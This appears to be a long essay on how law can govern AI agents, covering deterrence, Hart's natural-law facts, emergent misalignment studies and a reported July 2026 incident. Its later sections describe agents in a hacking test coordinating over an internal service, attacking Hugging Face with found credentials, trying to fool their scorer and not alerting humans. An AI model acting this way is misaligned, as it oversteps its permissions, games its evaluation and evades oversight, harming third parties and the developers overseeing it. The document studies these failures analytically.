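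These examples are not a fair test of deterrence, because nobody can list the frauds that fines prevented. Research on larger samples has mixed results. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that in the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Most of the effect came from other mills, whose managers had apparently learned that the regulator was serious. Simpson and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research on deterring corporate crime and found little clear effect from laws and punishment alone, but better results when authorities combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. Paper mills had regular inspections and mostly monitored their own discharges, so their managers could expect violations to be detected, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had designed their software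 to avoid detection.

The risk of losing a career may be a stronger incentive than fines on the firm. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for misleading financial statements, and 93% of them had lost their jobs by the end of the proceedings. The study does not show how many others behaved honestly because of that risk, but it does show that Stadler's loss of his severance pay was part of a common pattern. Although a company cannot be jailed, its employees can suffer personally for what they did on its behalf.

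### Which of these methods work on an AI system

A developer can keep the text that an AI agent reads and writes, its calls to other programs and the version of the weights it used. These records can be more complete than a company's files. But Volkswagen's documents were useful mainly because they showed engineers telling one another what they intended, and an AI agent's log may contain no comparable statement of purpose. Even if it does, the statement may not describe what caused the agent's behaviour.

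Volkswagen's software was easier to understand than its managers. Contag and colleagues (2017) extracted the program from cars' engine computers and found the instructions that checked whether the car was following the pattern of a test. Somebody had written those instructions, so a prosecutor could ask who wrote them and on whose orders. A neural network might learn to do the same without any such instructions. If a developer trained an engine controller by rewarding low emissions in the laboratory and good fuel economy on the road, the controller might learn to distinguish the two situations, even though nobody wanted it to cheat or discussed the possibility.

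A witness inside an AI system is also hard to find. Liang could hope to reduce his sentence by cooperating, and his interests diverged from those of his superiors as soon as the investigation began. Prosecutors cannot offer a model instance a shorter sentence, and another instance of the same model is hardly an independent source. A developer could train its agents to report wrongdoing, and their reports might be valuable to an investigator. But because the developer had trained them, a court would want to know whether the training had also taught them to overlook some wrongdoing.

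A model also has no salary, professional reputation, bank account or body. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that current law treats AI as property, so nobody can sue it. A court could order a developer to withdraw or retrain a harmful model, much as regulators made Volkswagen repair its cars or buy them back. This stops the harm, and may do so more reliably than imprisoning a person. But nobody expected the recall to deter the engine software, and there is no good reason yet to expect the threat of withdrawal to deter a model.

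The methods that governed Volkswagen therefore mostly apply to the firm behind an AI system. Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to trace the system's behaviour to the people in that firm. Courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then determine how developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's request was too general to show that she wanted any copying.

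Their method could help divide responsibility between the companies involved, but it cannot supply a human intention that never existed. A model may persistently pursue a goal that its developer neither chose nor noticed, and it would be misleading for a court to call that "intent". The same difficulty arises if a company divides a task among several agents, and one sends a certificate while another stores the fact that makes it false. If courts were willing to treat software like staff for this purpose, adding up the agents' information, as the First Circuit added up the employees', might establish what the company knew, but not that anyone meant to deceive the agency.

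Flagrant indifference is easier to apply to AI developers, because it depends on what the organisation did. The jurors in the bank's case had to consider whether it had told its employees about the law, checked that they complied and responded to warnings. A court could ask whether a developer had tested its engine controller on the road, how its engineers responded to any surprising results and whether managers had discouraged them from looking further. The court could answer these questions from emails and witnesses even if nobody could interpret the network. If the developer had tested carefully and found nothing, there would be no guilty mind to attribute to it, and a court could make it pay only under a rule of strict liability.

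## Hill's objection: opaque humans are alike, opaque AI systems are not

Hill argues that people can tolerate one another's opacity because human minds are alike, and that nobody can rely on a similar likeness in AI. Prosecutors could work out what Volkswagen's engineers had intended partly because engineers want familiar things, such as keeping their jobs and staying out of prison. Hill grants premise 1 of the equal-opacity argument, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, but rejects premise 2, that AI therefore needs no more transparency than people do.

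Hill builds his case on a quotation that Zerilli and colleagues had used against their opponents. It comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who wants AI to be transparent because he fears that it could destroy humanity. Muehlhauser had admitted that scientists know little about how the brain works. They can see that a person ducks when someone swings a bat at his eyes, but not much of what happens in the brain in between. Hill replies that such processes are hidden but "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". Nearly everyone ducks, they will still duck next year, and ducking endangers nobody.

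Hill says that opaque AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it finds a strange way to fulfil its instructions. No human decision-maker would choose that, however little anyone knows about how humans decide. Hill adds that plausible explanations from the AI would not be reassuring, because they could hide the part of the process that ought to alarm people.

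Hill's less dramatic example is bias. Zerilli and colleagues had answered worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that people are biased too, and that compulsory software updates could do for machines what training courses do for professionals. Hill thinks this answer works only if AI is racist in the same ways people are. An algorithm might find new ways, such as marking down applicants for a combination of shopping habits that nobody had connected with race. Part of his support for this is weak. He cites a paper that relies on mathematical results about the impossibility of algorithmic fairness, but those results apply to any imperfect prediction about groups that differ in how often the predicted event occurs. A human judge who estimates the risk of reoffending faces the same conflict between measures of fairness.

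Hill denies that he is applying a double standard. If new kinds of human appeared who changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to other people, he would not trust them with decisions either. He also accepts that if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed slowly and had proved predictable over a long time, it might not differ from people in any way that matters. Greater transparency is therefore not the only remedy, because a long record of observation could also justify trust in an opaque system, provided the system stayed the same.

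### Hart's five facts about people

Hill does not discuss law, but the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already argued that legal systems depend on facts about human beings that could have been different. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined people who had shells like giant land crabs and could get their food from the air. They would have little need for rules against violence and theft. In a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), abridged in michaelgheller's *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart*, he listed five facts that explain why every society has certain rules. These rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law, give people who want to survive a reason to cooperate voluntarily. Without some voluntary cooperation, nobody could coerce those who refuse to cooperate.

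People are vulnerable to attack, so everyone benefits from a ban on killing. An AI agent has no body to injure, and if its operator deletes an instance, another copy of the same weights can replace it. So the agent gains nothing from the ban, even though people still need protection from the agent.

People are also approximately equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, so mutual restraint makes sense even for the strong. Equality also makes punishment possible, because law-abiding people can overpower an offender together. AI agents are not approximately equal to people. They are weaker in that a company can switch off the computers that run them, and stronger in that they can work much faster than people and in much larger numbers. Hart thought that if some people became vastly more powerful than others, sanctions would fail and the weak would have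 to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get.

Hart's third fact is limited altruism. Angels would not need rules against harming others, and devils "prepared to destroy, reckless of the cost to themselves" would make such rules impossible. Most people are somewhere in between. An AI agent could be as indifferent to its own losses as these devils, even without malice, because it may not value its own survival, money or freedom.

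Societies need property because food and shelter are scarce, and they need enforceable promises because people divide their labour. AI agents depend on scarce things too, mainly chips and electricity, but their operators usually pay for these. An agent can take someone else's property, as Arbel and colleagues' home assistant did when it used a defence contractor's network. It can also negotiate a contract, but since it owns nothing, the rule about promises works only if someone else pays when the agent breaks one.

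Finally, people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that the rules benefit everyone, but some give in to temptation. Hart thought the main purpose of sanctions is to protect people who obey voluntarily from those who would exploit them. This assumes that offenders are a minority. Among instances of one model there may be no law-abiding majority, because they all share any flaw in the weights.

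Hart also mentions in the 1958 article that people's bodies change slowly enough for others to recognise the same individual over many years. Without this, nobody could hold a borrower to last year's promise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that AI systems could one day qualify as persons, though they don't think any current system does. Even then, they would not simply give such systems the rights and duties of human beings, because artificial persons would differ from humans in their identity over time, what they need to continue existing and their motives for cooperating. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, similarly expects AI agents to challenge theories of law because these agents have new abilities and incentives.

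Ayres and Balkin could answer that this matters little as long as the law addresses the people who deploy AI, since Hart's facts are still true of them. This is a good answer if deployers can foresee and control what their agents do. It becomes weaker as agents act with less supervision, because penalizing deployers can prevent only the harm they are able to prevent.

Hart's list also supports Hill less than it first appears to. It mostly describes the circumstances in which people live, such as scarcity and the danger of attack, and includes little about how they reach decisions. Hart thought people's purposes beyond survival were too varied to settle what else the law must contain. On his account, law presupposes only a minimal shared human nature, which people with very different minds could have.

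### Filling the gaps in instructions

Similarity between minds matters more when someone has to interpret an instruction. Hart discusses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a parent asks someone to show the children a game and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The parent did not mean that sort of game, even if she had never thought of dice. Hart explains that people interpret one another's words in light of "assumed common human objectives".

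Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply a similar idea to AI using the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what each party gets for every action in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. If a hurricane destroys the crop, courts and custom supply the missing terms, so the parties can still work out what they owe each other.

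Developers have the same problem when they write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a group of targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such mistakes are largely unavoidable because designers cannot list everything they care about.

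They compare a robot and a human worker whose job is to carry boxes across a room. A vase of water appears in the way. The robot knocks it over if its reward function counts only boxes. The worker walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases either. She expects that if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would feel ashamed. Her employer can safely leave vases out of the contract because both of them know what other people would think of breaking one.

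Employers rely on these unwritten terms even when they pay for results. A school that paid teachers only for test scores would encourage them to neglect everything the tests do not measure, so economists have argued that a fixed salary may be better. But a fixed salary works only if teachers have another reason to teach well. Outcome review has the same limitation, because a regulator that counts the cyclists a company's vans hit still relies on the drivers' ordinary decency to prevent the many kinds of harm it does not count.

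Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not want developers to build one community's norms into an AI system, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that a trauma patient urgently needs, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps the patient believes it is sacred. They suggest training the system to predict which actions a community would condemn and to count that condemnation as a loss, much as a person feels guilt. A law could require this ability without specifying the norms, which would be a compromise between specifying values and making a rule about harm.

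Since 2018, language models have largely learned the first half of this. A model trained on large amounts of human writing can explain why a removal worker should avoid the vase and when she might reasonably knock it over. It is harder to know whether the model will act on that knowledge, and whether it will still do so after a developer adjusts it for an unrelated purpose.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

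An experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025 makes this question pressing. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally gives helpful and inoffensive answers, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of requests for computer code and answers containing security flaws. The examples did not mention politics, violence or money. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

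*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the researchers' figures. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared, so the change depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as on the code itself.

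A human programmer who picked up careless habits from a bad textbook would not start admiring dictators. People do sometimes become generally more dishonest after getting away with one kind of cheating, but the programmer's colleagues could safely assume that the textbook had not changed her politics. If they had made the same assumption about a language model, it would have been wrong in up to a fifth of the model's answers.

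Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are easier to overlook in training data. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a different model by rewarding incorrect answers, without showing it any examples to imitate.

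Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a method that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, and found one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, that was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The written reasoning of some models they had trained by reward also referred to adopting a "bad boy" persona.

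Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller open-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. When he blocked it throughout the fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the original model, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the method is not yet a practical safeguard. His results are also less clear-cut than those of Betley and colleagues. In his fine-tuning runs, flawed code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was presented as teaching material. He tested only one model, but this suggests that apparent intention may not have the same influence in every model.

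The experiments are good evidence for part of Hill's objection, because they show that a small and apparently limited change can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody would expect of a person. But they give little support to his claim that AI systems are all different from one another, since the same effect appeared in models from several developers. They also show that the damage can be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to restore a model trained on flawed code, whereas reforming a dishonest person takes much longer.

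It is also unclear how often this would happen by accident, because most of the researchers wrote or generated the bad examples on purpose. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varies between questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. If later research improves these predictions, the behaviour will be less surprising, though still unlike a person's.

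### Psychopaths, companies and human writing

One reply to Hill is that human minds are not all alike. Psychopaths feel little guilt or sympathy, so they lack the internal penalty that keeps the worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example away from the vase. The law still governs them, mostly by the ordinary rules. The Model Penal Code, for example, excludes from the insanity defence any condition that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

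This refutes the claim that law can govern only people who have a conscience. It does not show that law could work if most people lacked one, since Hart's account of sanctions requires offenders to be a minority. Most of the other facts Hart lists are also true of a psychopath. He can be hurt, he is no stronger than his neighbours, and he wants to stay out of prison. When someone's mind differs in ways that make threats of punishment useless, the law makes separate arrangements. Courts do not expect a six-year-old to be as careful as an adult, and if a man did not understand what he was doing, they may send him to a hospital instead of a prison. In both cases, other people have to supervise someone whom threats cannot control.

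Companies seem to be a better counterexample, because they have no human nature. They can outlive their founders by centuries and may be far more powerful than anyone they injure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Google as an artificial agent and consider what happened when its photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Google had reason to care because its employees and shareholders have consciences, and because offended customers and advertisers can leave. A company therefore responds to human norms through the people who work for it and deal with it. The people around an AI system do not make its individual decisions the way Volkswagen's engineers and managers made the company's, so the example of companies gives little reason to expect an AI agent to respond to norms by itself.

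Another reply is that language models are not alien minds, because they learn from human writing. Emergent misalignment partly supports this, since a model that praises dictators and suggests robbing banks resembles a film villain more than an alien mind. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces the relevant features in four open-weight models to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agents. Yet fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples that a language model had produced from the same material did. The way the model took on the villains' character therefore depended on details of training that have no obvious counterpart in human life. Learning from human writing makes a model's behaviour easier to recognise, but it does not mean that the model changes for the same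 reasons people do.

More basically, Hill's claim that no human would behave like the AI in the paperclip story will not persuade readers who find the story far-fetched. Hill says only that equal transparency is not enough if Bostrom and Muehlhauser are right. He also makes people look safer than they are by choosing a disaster that no human would want. People have built enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions, and a frightened leader with ordinary motives could decide to use them. The human mind is safe in Hill's sense only because it would not destroy humanity to make paper clips. Emergent misalignment is better evidence for his view because it does not depend on assumptions about superintelligence.

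### Relying on an agent's record

People vary a good deal, and models from different developers can go wrong in the same way, so Hill's objection therefore fails if it means that people are alike and AI systems are not. It also fails if it means that law works only among agents with a shared human nature, because companies obey laws and the shared nature that Hart thought necessary is minimal. The objection survives as a claim about what one can infer from an agent's past conduct. A delivery company can send a driver with a ten-year safety record on a route-planning course without worrying that the course will make her hostile to pedestrians. Nobody has tested this, but everyone knows enough about people to assume it. Emergent misalignment shows that a developer cannot make the same assumption about a model after fine-tuning it on route planning.

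Outcome review depends heavily on such assumptions. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen answers from a model and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its answers are bad, because a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But that estimate applies only to the version she tested and the kind of question she asked. If all 300 questions were about code, she would learn nothing about the model's advice on making money quickly. She could fill that gap for a human programmer from general knowledge of people, but for a model she has to ask more questions, and ask them again whenever the developer changes it.

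Looking inside the model might also help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training method would cause misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. This somewhat supports Hill's conclusion that AI should be more transparent than people, at least to its developers and auditors. It supports a specification of values less, because a law could require developers to test a model broadly after each significant change and leave them to decide how to train it. Someone would still have to decide which answers count as failures. Wang and colleagues counted answers that showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not answers that merely expressed a wish for more power. A regulator could take the illegal acts from existing law, but it would have to decide for itself whether to count the wish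 for power.

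## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: hundreds of agents failing together

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, most of them copies of one model, took part in a single attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, when one delivery driver runs a red light, the company's other drivers do not run red lights at the same moment. Courts and insurers depend on accidents happening separately, because they are used to dealing with a few at a time.

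OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

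OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate, but they all installed software through the same internal service. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task worked out how to leave a message there asking for help, and others soon found it and replied. Two employees of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

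On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. The next day agents discovered weaknesses in the company's systems, and hundreds joined the attack. They ran their own commands on its servers and copied private data until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

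### What the agents were after

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that would mark their answers worked.

Within hours, agents on the board had discovered how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their logs and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent the next two days looking for ways to fool this check, and hoped that files on Hugging Face would help. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face because they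 shared the same mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

The evidence about motive comes mostly from the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the AI listed every motive it could find. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, so the two explanations overlap for most of these agents. It also found that 25 had received an assignment from another agent or were taking a share of the work, and that 21 wrote about helping other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

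These figures are uncertain, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, produced them. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications carefully. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasons may also not describe what caused its behaviour. The agents' conduct is better evidence of the cause. They had been working on ways to fool the scorer before the attack began, and one of the main coordinators lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test.

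Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a person had written that in an email, a prosecutor could use it as good evidence of knowledge.

### Shared weights and shared messages

OpenAI could start a thousand copies of one model, whereas a company that wants a thousand drivers has to hire a thousand different people. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with more safeguards. A third model, also internal, did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July its agents found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the internal service at OpenAI.

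Copies of one model may do the same thing in the same situation without any contact. The transcripts show signs of this. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier, and two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox. OpenAI traced some of these habits to training, which had sometimes rewarded the internal model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. Its review of one training run also found that agents shared information with each other without permission, and that this became more serious as training went on.

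The agents that OpenAI launched had the same weights, but not all of them misbehaved, since most never used the board. The task an agent received made a large difference. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Communication can make agents fail together even if they have little else in common. One agent found the login details, and hundreds could then use them. On the morning of 11 July, another agent showed that one method of attack worked, and the share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined, so shared weights cannot explain their participation. But both models came from OpenAI, and similar training may have inclined both to cooperate with other agents.

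Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same agents with and without a message board, and by mixing in models from other developers. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. The cause matters because keeping agents apart stops them from spreading a bad idea, but does not help if every copy has the same idea independently.

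About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, so at most about 50 of the 500 came from that group. The others had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to matter. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that stayed out altogether because it judged the attack malicious. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

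No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for one. At Volkswagen, by contrast, an employee eventually told the regulators.

The agents were also unusually willing to make sacrifices for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would likely make them fail their own tests, because the results might help the others. The hope of a shorter sentence gave a Volkswagen engineer a reason to testify against his colleagues, but it probably would not have tempted these agents.

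### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a company runs n agents and each has a probability p of failing in a given year. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two agents. If r is 0, one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails, and if r is 1, they always fail together. The expected number of failures is np, whatever r is.

The variance measures how far the total tends to be from that expected number. Each agent contributes p(1 − p). Each agent is also paired with n − 1 others, and every pairing adds r times the same amount, so

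variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r).

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With 1,000 agents and a failure rate of 1%, it grows quickly as r rises:

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice by watching two agents, more than triples the standard deviation, because each agent is correlated with 999 others and the small effects add up.

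The standard deviation doesn't show what a typical year looks like. Suppose a common cause of failure, such as a misleading document that all the agents read, has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Each agent has a 71% chance of depending on the common cause, which means it fails if the cause occurs and not otherwise. The remaining agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing. The probability that two agents both depend on the common cause is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5, so the correlation between their failures is about 0.5. About 3 of the 1,000 agents fail in 99 years out of 100, and about 710 fail in the other year. The average is still 10 failures a year, but the company will almost never see a year with 10.

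An auditor who examined the agents in an ordinary year would estimate a failure rate of 0.3% and might reasonably approve them. She could check more transcripts and become more confident in the same misleading figure. To learn about the bad year, she would have to create the conditions that cause it, for example by giving the agents impossible tasks and a way to communicate.

Nobody can calculate r for OpenAI's agents from one incident, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation also depends on the situation. Only some of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the board, so r was not close to 1 for that decision. But once agents were on the board and an attack was under way, almost all of them behaved alike.

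### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying agents from several developers should make this less likely, but perhaps by less than a company expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors even when they came from different developers.

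Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer that people who get it wrong often choose too. But similar results have appeared elsewhere. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after allowing for their accuracy. It also found that models used as judges favoured models resembling themselves, which is another reason for caution about GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the attack.

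The resemblance extends to tasks without a correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. The result suggests that models from different developers may also come up with the same bad plan. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

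When many decision-makers depend on the same algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture, the effect on an individual can be severe. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same program in the same way, the chance is one in five. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found that all the available systems failed on the same input more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

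Competition may not solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluators or with a shared algorithm that is a little more accurate. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, but when both choose it, they can hire worse employees overall. If the first firm overlooks a good applicant, a second firm with separate evaluators may spot her, but one using the same algorithm will overlook her too. The result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the people, so it shows only that competition can fail in this way.

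### Insurers and courts

An insurer can promise to pay for accidents because it covers many people who are unlikely to have them at the same time. Suppose it insures the 1,000 agents for $1 million each, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, $21 million will cover the claims in more than 999 years out of 1,000. In the example with a common cause, the insurer needs about $710 million for the bad year. Insuring more agents does not help much when failures have a correlation of 0.5, because the standard deviation of total claims stays at about seven times the expected total. If failures were independent, that ratio would fall as the number of agents grew.

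The Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the paper that the industry could pay $400 million or $500 million for one company's faulty agent, but could not afford a mishap that caused 10,000 losses at once. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude almost any claim arising from a customer's use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

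The exclusions are weaker evidence than they may seem. Verisk's forms are optional, so we can't tell from them how many policies exclude AI, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Insurers are also wary of AI because they have few past claims to base prices on, which would be a problem even if failures were independent. Some insurers do cover AI errors. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering such policies with underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

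Insurers also have experience with losses that come together, such as those from hurricanes and earthquakes. They cap payouts, buy insurance of their own and cover customers in different parts of the world. Covering different regions gives less protection against a flaw in a widely used program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide in a few hours. If private insurers withdraw, governments can step in, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by agreeing to share the cost of future terrorism claims. Such a scheme may keep insurance available, but it also weakens the effect of insurers' prices on AI companies.

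Simultaneous failures pose a different problem for courts, which develop standards of care gradually, as one person's accident leads to a judgment that others can learn from. After *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a farmer with a smouldering haystack could know that his good intentions would not protect him from liability. But if hundreds of agents fail in the same weekend, there is no earlier judgment to learn from, and all the victims need compensation at once.

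Learned Hand's formula can also understate the danger, because the expected number of failures is 10 whether the agents fail separately or together, but joint failures often do more harm per failure. A city can cope if one hospital's scheduling system breaks down each month, because patients can go elsewhere, but not if all its hospitals lose their systems on the same day. A court could count this extra harm as part of the loss if someone brought evidence of it, but in a lawsuit between one patient and one hospital, both sides may lack a reason to do so.

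These difficulties give regulators a reason to test agents in large groups, or restrict how they communicate, before they are widely used. The difficulties are a weaker reason for specifying agents' values, because a developer could prevent most of the harm by isolating its agents, whatever their dispositions, and the agents at OpenAI could already write that the attack was wrong.

### People also fail together

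Human errors are often correlated. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion because each feared that the others would withdraw first. Orders can also lead many people to make the same error. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give another person what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level.

Shared training can do more damage. For decades doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of sudden infant death. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) argue in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain alone. The doctors were honest and had learned from the same sources. The law did not prevent these deaths,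 and a court that judged each doctor by what a reasonable colleague would have done would have found nothing wrong.

So correlated failure also happens among people, but they have some protection that the agents in July lacked. People differ in temperament and knowledge, and a few dissenters can change what the others do. When Milgram had two apparent fellow participants refuse to continue, only 4 of 40 people went to the highest shock level. On the agents' board, one agent dissented in this way, and no others visibly followed. A developer might be able to create more dissent by having models with different training check one another, though the research on shared errors suggests that the developer would have to test whether the models really disagreed.

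One advantage of copying is that a developer can correct every copy at once, whereas health campaigns had to persuade millions of parents to change how they put their babies to bed. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family by 23 July, although it found one more version still running on 29 July. In preliminary experiments, it also found that the instructions and software it uses in a commercial product reduced a model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%, an improvement no employer could promise from a training course.

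A repair only works if it addresses the right cause. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving one another messages since May, and in early July their activity crashed the internal service. OpenAI removed the weakness they had exploited, erased the message board and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents still had the same dispositions and many had impossible tasks, and by the next day they had found another way to communicate. Making each agent less likely to misbehave also helps less when agents can communicate, because one that finds a way in can tell all the others.

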